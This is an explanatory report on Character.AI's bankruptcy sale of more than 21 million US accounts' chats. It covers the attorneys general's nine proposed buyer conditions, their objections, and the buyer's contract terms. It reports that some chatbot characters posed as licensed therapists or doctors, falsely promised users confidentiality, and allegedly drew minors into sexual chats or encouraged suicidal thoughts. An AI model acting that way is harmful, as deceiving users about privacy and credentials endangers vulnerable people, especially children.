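# The conditions 42 attorneys general sought on any buyer of Character.AI's chat data

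## Character.AI's bankruptcy and what is being sold

Character.AI is an online platform where people chat with AI characters. Its operator, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and put its assets up for sale, including the stored chats of more than 21 million US accounts. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale and asked the court to set conditions for any buyer.

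### The platform and its chats

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. They opened the website to the public in September 2022 and released a mobile app in May 2023. Users make a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). They can talk to their own characters or other people's, by text or audio call. A language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) predicts what the character would say next from its description and the conversation so far. By August 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 100 million characters, and users spent over 2 billion minutes a month chatting with them. The basic service is free, and a subscription costs $9.99 a month.

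Character.AI works more like a companion chatbot, which is built to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with its user, than a search engine, which most people leave once they finish a task. People talk with its characters for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Some characters have also posed as therapists or doctors. When two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested one of the therapists, it produced the line "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from a filing by the states. A chatbot cannot keep such a promise because the company holds the transcript.

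Kentucky goes further and alleges that the human-like design induces users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions". That is a plaintiff's reading of the design. Whether or not it is correct, the archive is unusual because long role-play with a sympathetic character invites disclosures that a shopping history or a list of email addresses does not contain.

Many of the users were children. In October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from talking to its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The ban took effect that November and covered only open-ended chat. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they choose a scenario for AI characters to act out. Kentucky alleges that children could still get into open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate.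 Even if perfectly enforced, the ban would only have stopped new conversations, and the platform had already been collecting chats for three years.

### The bankruptcy filing

The company filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The case is number 26-11603 in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, before Judge Brendan Shannon. Character Technologies is the "debtor", the usual term for the bankrupt company. It has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

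The company has given slightly different accounts of what went wrong. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), addressed to its users, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it put its high costs first, writing that these, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to support the business.

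Character.AI's costs look like a bigger problem than its legal trouble. In a 2024 wrongful death suit over a 14-year-old boy, the plaintiff alleged that a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without the lawsuits. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

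Character.AI lost money with some 20 million monthly users, so any buyer will have to cut its costs or find new income, and the chat archive is one possible source of income.

The company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that otherwise it would wind the platform down. It also told them that its privacy policy still applied and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

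### How a Section 363 sale works

A debtor can run its ordinary business without asking the judge, but it needs the court's approval under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code to sell assets outside that business. Buyers like these sales because they can take the assets "free and clear" of the seller's debts and most claims against it. Character Technologies asked for a sale on those terms.

The process runs roughly as follows. The dates are the ones the company first published, in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

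1. **The debtor looks for a first bidder.** An investment bank, here Houlihan Lokey, contacts possible buyers. One of them signs a full contract and becomes the stalking horse, the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for the auction. Rivals can see the price and terms they have to beat.
2. **The stalking horse may get a break-up fee.** It has spent money investigating the assets and may still lose them to someone else, so the debtor often agrees to pay it a fee if that happens. For the platform and its user data, the proposed fee was $350,000 on a bid of $10 million. A rival would therefore have had to pay $10.35 million just to leave the debtor as well off as before.
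3. **The court approves bidding rules.** Judge Shannon did so on November 4. Bids were due by noon on November 24.
4. **Interested parties object.** The general deadline for objections to the sale was November 18, six days before the deadline for bids. After the auction, parties could raise only a few further points, such as how the company had run the auction or changes to a stalking horse's contract.
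5. **The debtor holds an auction.** The company scheduled it for December 1. If no qualified rival appears there is nothing to auction, and the stalking horse normally wins at its opening price. The debtor may choose an offer that is "higher or otherwise better", so it can prefer a lower bid that is more likely to close.
6. **The judge holds a sale hearing.** The company first announced December 3 and 4 for this. The judge hears the remaining objections and considers whether the debtor has a sound business reason for the sale, ran a fair process and found a buyer acting in good faith.
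7. **The judge signs a sale order.** This order approves the transfer and can attach conditions to it.

A state that wants to bind the buyer to particular duties therefore has two obvious places to put them, the contract and the sale order. The stalking horse's contract matters even if that bidder loses, because later bidders start from it. If it contains no duties towards users, a rival who volunteers some takes on a cost that the first bidder avoided.

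The money from the sale goes to creditors in an order of priority set by law, so they have reason to want a high price. The two opening bids, described below, total $30 million. The company owes more than $50 million, so those bids would repay less than 60 cents on the dollar, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy and without counting the company's other assets. The company's managers also have a duty to get good value for the creditors.

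Most users, such as those with free accounts, are not creditors. The exceptions include subscribers who are owed refunds and families with claims for damages. For everyone else, the sale puts their privacy at risk and gives them no share of the proceeds. Conditions that protect users may also lower what bidders will pay, which would leave less money for creditors. Few users will hire a bankruptcy lawyer over this, and the attorneys general have been the main ones arguing their side in court.

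### Disney's licence and the sale of the platform

The company split its assets between two transactions.

Disney is the stalking horse in one of them. The company's contract with Disney Worldwide Services, Inc. is dated October 13, the day after the bankruptcy filing. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to company intellectual property. Disney could use the technology indefinitely, but Character Technologies would still own it and could sell it to someone else. The deal also includes certain legal claims, and the company's proposed order for it would approve releases and waivers as part of a single package.

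Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025 over the platform's unauthorised use of Disney characters. A year later, Disney hired Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former chief executive, as its chief technology officer (Knapp, 2026, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*). The two companies also signed a transition services agreement on September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. On November 11, the states objected to the Disney transaction as well.

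The other transaction covers the app, the brand, the models that generate the characters' replies, and the user data. It had no stalking horse when the company published its sale notice on November 5, though the bidding rules allowed the company to name one later. The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million for the consumer platform and user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That was half the opening bid for the licence. Most of the argument over users' chats concerns this sale of the platform and data.

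### What the user data contains

The sale covers more than the text of the chats. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and to metadata, which is information about the conversation other than its words, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The metadata includes IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and often reveal its rough location, and possibly other location data. The data also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Those users may not know the scores exist.

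In October, the states gave a longer inventory of the company's holdings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It included account details, the contents of audio calls, records of behaviour on the platform, device identifiers and subscribers' payment information. A given buyer would not necessarily receive all of it. The collection is so sensitive because it links conversations to identifying details. A confession typed to a fictional character is fairly harmless if nobody can tell who typed it, but much less so when it is stored with a profile and an IP address.

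The public descriptions of the chats come from the attorneys general, who oppose the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the archive includes chats in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations, and others in which users confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The office does not say how many there are of either kind. The lawsuits and outside testing make it hard to doubt that such chats exist, but their share of the archive is unknown.

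The account figures have a firmer origin in the lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed on January 8, 2026 against the company and its two founders. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman accuses the defendants of unfair and deceptive practices and of releasing a product they knew was unsafe for children. In October the states cited his complaint for two figures from the company's records: more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 13, 2025, and more than 2.1 million of those with a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny traced the figures to the complaint. The attorneys general used rounded versions in November, and most press coverage repeats those.

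There are a few things to keep in mind about these numbers:

- They count accounts, and one person can open several. The Illinois office itself slips between the two, with "21 million users" in a headline and "21 million U.S. accounts" in the text below it.
- They were 19 months old when the company filed for bankruptcy. People will have opened accounts since then and deleted others.
- They leave out everyone outside the United States.
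- The figure for minors depends on the birthdates that users typed in. A child who claimed to be 18 or over counts as an adult.

The last point probably matters most. Roughly one account in ten belonged to a declared minor, and the true share is likely higher, because children have reason to overstate their age on a site like this and adults have little reason to understate theirs. Nobody has published a good estimate of the true figure.

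The opening bid of $10 million works out to about 46 cents for each of the 21.6 million accounts, assuming the app, the brand and the models are worth nothing.

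## What the attorneys general asked the court to require

The attorneys general set out their demands in three main filings between October 14 and late November 2026. At first they listed duties for whoever bought the platform. By late November they also wanted children's chats excluded from the sale and the leading bidder rejected. Press reports tend to treat these filings as one, partly because the officials who signed them describe them differently.

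### The October 14 notice

Two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a "notice of interest and reservation of rights". They wrote that they wanted "to put all parties on notice" of the regulatory problems any sale would have to deal with. After that, no bidder could plausibly claim to be unaware of them. As Bot Mutiny points out, the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, and the states did not use it to ask Judge Shannon to decide anything.

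The notice is 28 pages long, and more than 300 with its exhibits, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The exhibits are Kentucky's lawsuit, a 2024 complaint against Character.AI in a Texas federal court, and a petition from Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which alleges that one of the characters presented itself as a licensed doctor.

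The states had four main concerns: the safety of the product, weak age checks, chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and the privacy of what users had typed. Several had been investigating the company since the 2024 wrongful death suit, and they wrote that they had found possible violations in all four areas. They had also tried to negotiate terms with the company, but the two sides "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. The conditions in the notice may therefore resemble those the states had already sought from Character Technologies.

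The states also reserved the right to object later to the bidding rules, a sale, or a Chapter 11 plan (the document that settles how creditors get paid). They kept the option to request a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on a proposed sale of customers' data, and to bring their own enforcement actions.

### The nine October conditions

The notice lists nine conditions for any buyer of the platform or its user data. Bot Mutiny gives the fullest public list. Several of the conditions are short, so the notes on what a buyer would have to do are partly inference.

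1. Age checks must not rely only on the birthdate a user types in. The buyer would need a second method, such as checking identity documents or estimating age from a photo.
2. Minors' open-ended chats must be restricted. Character.AI already bans them, but the states object that it does so by choice and that a new owner could lift the ban whenever it liked. The buyer would lose that freedom.
3. Characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or lawyers must go. With more than 100 million characters on the platform, the buyer would have to search for these automatically and keep watching for new ones.
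4. The platform must have crisis safeguards. The buyer would need a way to notice that a user may be in danger, for example in a conversation about suicide, and to direct that person to help.
5. The buyer must run a privacy programme. That usually means written rules on who can see personal data and how long the company keeps it, with staff responsible for enforcing them.
6. Advertising opt-outs must work at the level of the account. Someone who opts out on a phone should not have to do it again on a laptop.
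7. The buyer may train or fine-tune models on chats only in ways that users, or their parents, have "validly consented" to. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) The buyer would have to work out what each user, or each child's parent, had agreed to before reusing a chat.
8. All users must get a chance to delete their data before any sale. This falls mainly on Character Technologies, though the buyer would have to wait and might receive a smaller archive.
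9. Misleading claims about safety, and about whether the characters are human, must end. The buyer would have to check its marketing and probably also the replies that characters give when users ask if they are real.

Most of the nine conditions concern how the buyer runs the business after the sale. Only the chance for users to delete their data affects what the buyer receives, and it depends on users hearing about the sale and acting in time. None of the conditions would keep a child's chats out of the sale unless the child or a parent acted.

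The public statements were already stronger than the nine conditions on the sale of the chats. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, saying on the day of the notice that bankruptcy must not be used to sell such personal information "to the highest bidder". The conditions would have allowed a sale to the highest bidder if that bidder met them.

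The conditions also vary a lot in how easily a court could enforce them. A court could fairly easily check whether an opt-out follows an account from one device to another. But "crisis safeguards" could mean anything from a pop-up with a helpline number to round-the-clock human review, so a judge who adopted that condition would need to specify what it requires.

### The ruling on the bidding rules

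The coalition's next filing, on October 23, was an objection to the auction rules and had little to do with users' chats. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia asked the court to cut the $700,000 break-up fee for Disney, then the only stalking horse, and to give rival bidders more time and better access to information. They also asked it not to use the auction rules to approve the legal releases that the company had granted Disney and its own former chief executive before the bankruptcy.

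The attorneys general mainly complained that the proposed sale rules would exclude bids worth more to Character.AI than Disney's. Rijo (2026), in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, explains that Disney had already paid $5.5 million, which the company would keep whoever won. Disney's $20 million bid was therefore worth only $14.5 million in new money. A rival bid of a little over $15.2 million would have left the company better off, even after it paid the fee owed to Disney. But the proposed rules set the minimum rival bid at $21.7 million, which excluded any bid between those two amounts.

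Eight more states joined this objection on October 28. They called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases", according to Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026).

At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objectors, as well as the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, which had objected separately. Disney kept its fee, and the $21.7 million minimum stayed in place. The judge's November 4 order rejected the objections to the bidding process "with prejudice", which means the states cannot raise them again in the same court.

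The attorneys general did get some changes. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) compares the final draft of the order with the previous one. The final draft postpones the auction and the sale hearing, first planned for November 23 and 24, by just over a week each. The company also cut a paragraph under which creditors who stayed silent would have counted as agreeing to the sale. That paragraph mattered because consent is one of the grounds on which a bankruptcy court can let a buyer take assets free and clear of someone's interest in them.

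The October 30 ruling covered how the auction would run but did not decide whether the court would approve the result. It left open for the sale hearing who could buy the platform, whether the chats could go with it, and what duties the buyer would take on. The nine conditions addressed these questions, so the states lost less than the headlines suggested.

The states had more success on the ombudsman. The US Trustee asked for one on October 27, and the coalition backed the request two days later. At the October 30 hearing, the judge encouraged the company to consider an appointment but did not require one, according to the legal news service MLex, as cited in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson on November 18, and Jones lists the appointment notice among the court filings. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*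 (2026) relays a later statement by North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, that the court ordered the appointment and that the ombudsman will report before any assets change hands.

### The November objection

The company had until November 14 to name a stalking-horse bidder for the assets Disney was not taking. If nobody objected by 9 p.m. on November 18, the choice would stand without a hearing.

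The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its proposed buyer on the last permitted day, a Saturday, and filed the signed contract the following Monday. Anyone who wanted to read the contract before objecting had about two days. The standard form the company had published earlier in the month contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), and in the signed version the buyer still took on no privacy or safety duties after the sale.

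The coalition, now 42 attorneys general, responded with a formal objection. The Illinois Attorney General dates it Monday, November 23, but Jones lists it in the court record under November 20. Both dates are after the published deadline, though the company had given the US Trustee extra time in October and may have done the same for the states.

The states asked the court to do three things:

- deny the proposed sale terms;
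- reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder;
- refuse its $350,000 break-up fee.

The attorneys general argued that any sale must, at a minimum, leave out children's chats and other sensitive data and come with conditions that protect users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) lists this fallback after their demand to block the sale. A judge who is unwilling to block the sale can still grant the fallback, in whole or in part.

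According to Jones, the states also want the court to exclude the models trained on the sensitive data. The press releases from Illinois and Oregon focus on the chats, as does most news coverage. The demand about models may prove the most expensive item on the list.

The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. They also objected that it could pass the chats to an affiliate or a later owner without notifying anyone. These objections suggest that the states want the buyer to be required to follow the existing policy, carry out deletions, and give notice before any resale. The October list does not mention resale, and it asks for deletion only before the sale.

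The states alleged that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given the court, the states or users. If so, the judge would be weighing the sale with less information than the bidders had. The states also argued that the chatbot service "appears to violate" state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which would make it hard for any buyer to run the platform lawfully without changing it.

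The officials who signed the objection describe it in slightly different ways. Giella reports that Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said "we are urging the court to change the terms of this auction". Rayfield said more bluntly that "no court should sign off on that", in a statement quoted by Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. Jackson asked the court to "block the sale of all of this data about children" while the states work through the legal steps needed to protect it, which sounds more like a pause than a permanent exclusion. Each emphasises a different part of the filing, which may be why some reports describe an attempt to stop the sale and others an attempt to regulate it.

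### How many states signed

News reports give the size of the coalition as 32, 39, 40, 41 or 42, and most of these figures are correct for at least one filing. The coalition began with more than 32 states, so it did not grow steadily from 32 to 42.

| Date | Filing | Signed or joined by |
|---|---|---|
| October 14 | Notice with the nine conditions | 39 states and DC |
| October 23 | Objection to the bidding rules | 31 states and DC |
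| October 28 | Eight missing states join that objection | 39 states and DC |
| By October 30 | Florida joins too | 40 states and DC |
| Late November | Objection to the Smirks and Pangs sale | 41 states and DC |

The "32 states" in some headlines are the 31 states and the District of Columbia that met the October 23 deadline. The eight that missed it, including Illinois and Virginia, had all signed the notice nine days earlier, and they joined the objection within the week. They gave no reason for the delay, but some offices may have needed longer to get approval for a formal objection.

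Florida, Maryland and Missouri joined the group between the October notice and the November objection, and Massachusetts left. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that the state had joined the notice. Massachusetts also signed the October 23 objection, but Illinois does not list it among the November signatories. Texas is the largest of the nine states that did not sign the November objection.

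Official releases contain two other figures. Oregon counted "at least 42 states" and the District behind the separate objection to Disney's licence, one more state than signed the objection to the platform sale. Massachusetts would account for the difference if it signed only the Disney filing, though this is a guess. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, referred in a statement to a coalition of 45. This is most likely a slip, because the summary and the list of participating offices in the same release, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), both give 42.

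The coalition is bipartisan, as the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) described it in October. Ellison and Bonta are Democrats, while Kentucky's Russell Coleman, whose lawsuit supplied much of the evidence, is a Republican. This makes it hard to dismiss the objection as one party's campaign against a technology company. But the number of states that sign an objection does not decide a judge's ruling, and 40 states and the District had already lost the argument over the bidding rules.

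### Which demands could stop the sale

The demands fall into three groups: a ban on anyone buying certain data, duties for any buyer, and objections to this bidder and how the company chose it. The table gives a rough judgment of whether the court could grant each demand and still approve the sale to Smirks and Pangs.

| Group | Demand | Compatible with this sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Data not for sale | Children's chats | Yes, if the buyer accepts a smaller archive |
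| Data not for sale | Other sensitive chats | Perhaps, but someone has to identify them first |
| Data not for sale | Models trained on those chats | Probably not |
| Duties on any buyer | Rules for running the platform (eight of the nine October conditions) | Yes, if the buyer agrees |
| Duties on any buyer | A chance to delete data before the sale | Yes, with a delay |
| Duties on any buyer | Honouring later deletion requests, and notice before a resale | Yes, if the buyer agrees |
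| Bidder and process | No break-up fee | Yes |
| Bidder and process | Reject the bidder or the sale terms | No |

The auction has made some of the objections to the bidder outdated. On December 2, Character Technologies announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The $350,000 break-up fee now matters only if this deal collapses, and there is no longer a lead bidder to reject. The remaining question about the bidder is whether the court should let this company buy the platform at all. A refusal would end the deal, although Character Technologies could still look for another buyer.

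A sale order could exclude children's chats by leaving out every account with a declared age under 18, which the company could find with a simple database search. That would miss children who gave a false birthdate, and the states argued in October that the company had probably classified much of minors' data as adult data. "Other sensitive data" would be harder to exclude, because a chat in which someone confesses to an eating disorder isn't labeled as sensitive. The court would have to define the category and decide who sorts the chats, and there may not be time to do that properly before the contract's closing deadline of December 31.

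The models are a bigger obstacle. The company's documentation, which Jones cites, confirms that it trains them on users' conversations. A court can order a seller to hold back files without changing the rest of the business much, but without the models, the buyer would get an app and a brand with nothing to produce the replies. Smirks and Pangs could run the characters on someone else's model, but it would then be making a different purchase and would presumably want a different price.

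Duties on the buyer look easiest to grant, since the judge could add them to the sale order in a few paragraphs. Giving users a chance to delete their accounts would mostly take time, since the company had already told them they could. It would mainly need to contact everyone and wait, which would leave only a few weeks before the closing deadline.

The other duties could conflict with the signed contract, which calls for a sale order that places no obligations on the buyer beyond those it has accepted, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). If the judge adds a duty that Smirks and Pangs dislikes, the company could agree to it or treat it as a reason not to close. Under the contract, even a modest rule about advertising opt-outs could stop the deal.

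A buyer that has more than tripled its opening bid is unlikely to walk away over opt-outs. When the company announced the auction result, its chief executive, Colin Adams, described the new owner as "committed to upholding" the platform's safety standards. If so, writing those standards into the order should add little burden for the buyer. The higher price also makes the judge's choice harder, because creditors now stand to lose a $32 million sale rather than a $10 million one if a condition drives the buyer away.

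## What the $10 million contract says about users' chats

Character Technologies' purchase agreement with Smirks and Pangs gives the buyer no duties towards users after the sale closes. The deal also needs a sale order, and one of the terms specified for it in the agreement conflicts with almost any duty Judge Shannon might place on the buyer.

### The blank template of November 5

The company filed a 48-page standard contract for the platform on November 5, giving bidders a common starting point. According to Rijo, it left blanks for the price, the deposit, the list of assets and the buyer's name, and it contained none of the nine October conditions.

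Two of the terms the contract did contain affect users indirectly. The assets would be sold "as is", so the buyer would accept any faults and have little recourse afterwards. The chats might have legal faults. If the buyer discovered in February that the company had collected a child's chats without a parent's permission, it could not expect any money back.

The other term concerned the states. Sale contracts usually let a buyer withdraw if the assets suffer serious damage, called a "material adverse effect", before closing. The company's lawyers evidently anticipated the states' opposition, because the form excluded the attorneys general's statements, filings, objections and investigations from that definition. A bidder who signed it could not have used this clause to back out just because 40 attorneys general opposed the sale.

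The template left out the October conditions, but that isn't damning. A form contract is the seller's opening draft, and a company short of cash had little reason to add duties before asking any bidder to accept them. The signed version is better evidence of what the two sides wanted, because the states' list had been public for a month by then.

### What the signed contract added

Character Technologies filed the signed 60-page agreement of November 16 with a 65-page comparison that marks every change from the template. The buyer owed a $1 million deposit within two days and had until December 31 to close, two weeks later than the exit date in the template.

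The previously blank list of assets had also been filled in, in a schedule the company filed two days before the signing. According to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026), the schedule includes the app, the models, the users' chats, advertising data and the accounts through which the platform earns money from other companies' ads.

The schedule also lists records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks among the items that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would receive. The company could use these records to honour users' choices without asking them again, but the contract doesn't require it to.

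Rijo reports that the signed version also includes statements, absent from the template, about privacy consents, age checks, minors and the company's dealings with state attorneys general. These look at first like protection for users. Lawyers call them representations, which are statements of fact that one side makes and the other can rely on. Jones describes what is probably one of them. Character Technologies told the buyer that it kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it.

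These statements lapse when the sale closes, and after that the buyer has no claim if they were false. Before closing, a buyer can normally refuse to complete the purchase if the seller's statements turn out to be seriously wrong. This arrangement is common in bankruptcy sales and doesn't necessarily suggest bad faith. The seller pays the proceeds to its creditors and often shuts down, so the buyer would soon have little to gain by suing.

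The statements would do little for users even if they never expired. Character Technologies made them to Smirks and Pangs, so a user could not ordinarily enforce them. They also describe what the company did in the past, so a statement that users had consented to certain uses of their chats does not limit the buyer to those uses.

The lapse affects how carefully the buyer is likely to check the consents. Before closing, it has good reason to find out whether they are real, since discovering a problem might let it withdraw or negotiate the price. After closing, discovering a problem would only hurt it. Anyone who wants the consent records checked properly should therefore want that done before December 31.

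### The sale order the buyer wanted

The contract sets out what the sale order must contain for the deal to go ahead, since Character Technologies can't promise what a judge will sign. Three of these requirements concern users.

Under the contract, the order must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", which would include users and their parents. This would rule out a sale in which chats are transferred only if the user agrees. It would not clearly settle what the buyer may do with the chats later. A judge could approve the transfer and still require the buyer to get permission before training a model on the chats.

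The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. Suppose a character encouraged a teenager to harm himself in September 2026. His family could still make a claim against Character Technologies, competing with other creditors for limited money, but the order would block a claim against Smirks and Pangs. Buyers in bankruptcy sales commonly ask for this protection, and few would bid for a platform with Character.AI's legal history without it. The protection doesn't cover interactions after closing, so if the same character did the same thing in January, the buyer would be responsible for its own conduct.

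The last term, that the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not agreed to, is the hardest to reconcile with the states' demands. For example, if the judge imposed the October rule on consent to model training and Smirks and Pangs refused it, the buyer could decline to close and would presumably get its deposit back.

The judge can still impose conditions, because a contract between two companies does not bind the court. But the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, can withdraw from the contract if he imposes a condition it does not want. In practice, the states therefore have to negotiate each duty with the company, which has the most reason to accept the least burdensome ones.

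The template's definition of serious damage to the assets did not include opposition from the attorneys general, but the signed contract lets a bidder leave if that opposition succeeds.

Some conditions avoid the conflict because they bind only the seller. For example, the judge could order Character Technologies to let users delete their chats before the sale closes, or to hold back certain accounts. The buyer might complain that it was getting less than it had paid for, but the order would place no obligation on it. A clause requiring the buyer to obey existing law is a less clear case. It would add no new rule, but it might let the bankruptcy court enforce that law, and a cautious buyer could object to that.

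The buyer's threat to leave is also weaker than it was in November. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company named a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, which can buy the platform if the first deal fails, so creditors would still get something. How much this helps the states depends on Immersive's contract, which may well require the same sale order.

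### The states' conditions against the contract

The Illinois Attorney General says the $10 million contract sets no limits on what the buyer does with the data. The attorneys general oppose the sale, but *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports the same from the court filing.

The table compares the main conditions with the contract as signed on November 16. The last column suggests what a sale order would have to contain to fill each gap.

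| Condition | What the contract provides | What a sale order would need |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the privacy policy | No duty | A duty to follow a named version of the policy |
| Honour deletion requests and opt-outs | No duty, though records of past opt-outs transfer | A duty covering new requests, unfinished ones and old opt-outs |
| Limits on use | None | A list of permitted purposes, such as running the service |
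| Limits on resale | None | A ban, or a rule that every later owner takes on the same duties |
| Notice of a later transfer | None to users, the states or the court | Notice before chats move, including to an affiliate |

The order would have to name a specific version of the privacy policy, because a buyer bound only to "the privacy policy" could rewrite it and comply with the new version. Character.AI has changed its policy before, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

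Where the middle column shows that the contract has no term on a subject, that doesn't mean the buyer has permission. Privacy and consumer protection laws apply to Smirks and Pangs whatever it signed, and two companies can't authorise each other to break the law. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports the states' complaint that nothing in the deal limits what the buyer could do with the data. The complaint correctly describes the deal but leaves open what the law forbids.

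The contract has no term on how the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, may use the chats, which could matter in a later lawsuit. If it gave the buyer an express right to use them for any purpose, and the judge approved it, the buyer could cite his approval in its defence. Without such a term, his approval would do very little to establish which uses are lawful. The buyer does want express approval of the transfer itself, and could cite that approval against a user who argued that the chats should never have been transferred.

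Even if general law already applies to the buyer, conditions in the sale order would be easier to enforce. A state that relies on general law has to find out what the buyer did, investigate, and sue, possibly years later. If the duty is in the sale order, the states can go back to the same court and cite the term the buyer broke. One order could also protect every user on the same terms, whereas general law varies from state to state.

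### A deletion request the day after closing

Suppose the sale closes on December 31 and an adult user asks on January 1 for her chats to be deleted. She would be dealing with the buyer. Character Technologies had told users that they could delete their accounts, but the buyer has made no such promise in the contract.

Her request may well still succeed. The buyer is taking over a working app, and the simplest course is to keep its delete button. Some states, including California, also give residents a legal right to deletion. Users in other states have less legal recourse if the buyer removes the button or responds slowly. Someone who requested deletion on December 30 and was still waiting at closing would face the same uncertainty, so an order should cover unfinished requests.

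According to ConductAtlas, the current policy lets the company keep a character active after its creator deletes her account, if she had made the character available to other people. Its description might include a good deal about her own life. Requiring the buyer to keep the current policy would preserve this exception.

Deletion after closing also doesn't remove copies the buyer has already shared. If the buyer sent the archive to another company on the day of closing and deleted its own copy the next day, the other company would still have her chats.

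### A transfer to an affiliate

An affiliate is a company under the same ownership. The owners of Smirks and Pangs could set up a second company, move the chats there, and leave the app where it was. Under the contract they wouldn't have to tell users, the states or the court.

If the sale order bound only Smirks and Pangs to honour deletion requests, the affiliate holding the chats could argue that the order did not apply to it. To prevent this, the order would have to impose the same duties on anyone who received the chats.

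Keeping the privacy policy would do little to prevent sharing with a buyer's affiliates, since the policy allows disclosure to affiliates, according to ConductAtlas. It would offer more protection against a sale to an unrelated party. In the policy, the company told users that it did not sell personal information for money, and a buyer bound by that statement could hardly sell the archive to a data broker for cash.

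The Consumer Federation of America has warned the judge that data brokers and advertising technology firms could exploit the chats, Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard*. The existing policy only partly addresses this concern because, according to ConductAtlas's summary, it already authorises tailored advertising, inferences about what users like, and disclosure to advertising and analytics providers. Addressing the concern about advertisers therefore requires limits on how the chats are used as well as on their resale.

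Control of the chats could also change hands if the owners sold Smirks and Pangs itself. A ban on selling data would not apply, because the chats would stay on the same servers and belong to the same company, but somebody new would decide what happened to them. The warning in the Illinois Attorney General's summary about a handover to "a new owner" covers this possibility. A notice rule would need to cover a sale of the company as well as a sale of its files.

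### A new model trained on old chats

A buyer would probably get the most value from the archive by training AI on it. It could use the years of conversations and the existing models to make a new companion chatbot and sell it under another name.

The contract has no term against training AI models on users' chats. The privacy policy allows such training, so a duty to follow the policy would not prevent it either, at least for users who had validly agreed to the policy. The October condition that addresses the problem most directly requires valid consent from the user or the parent for training.

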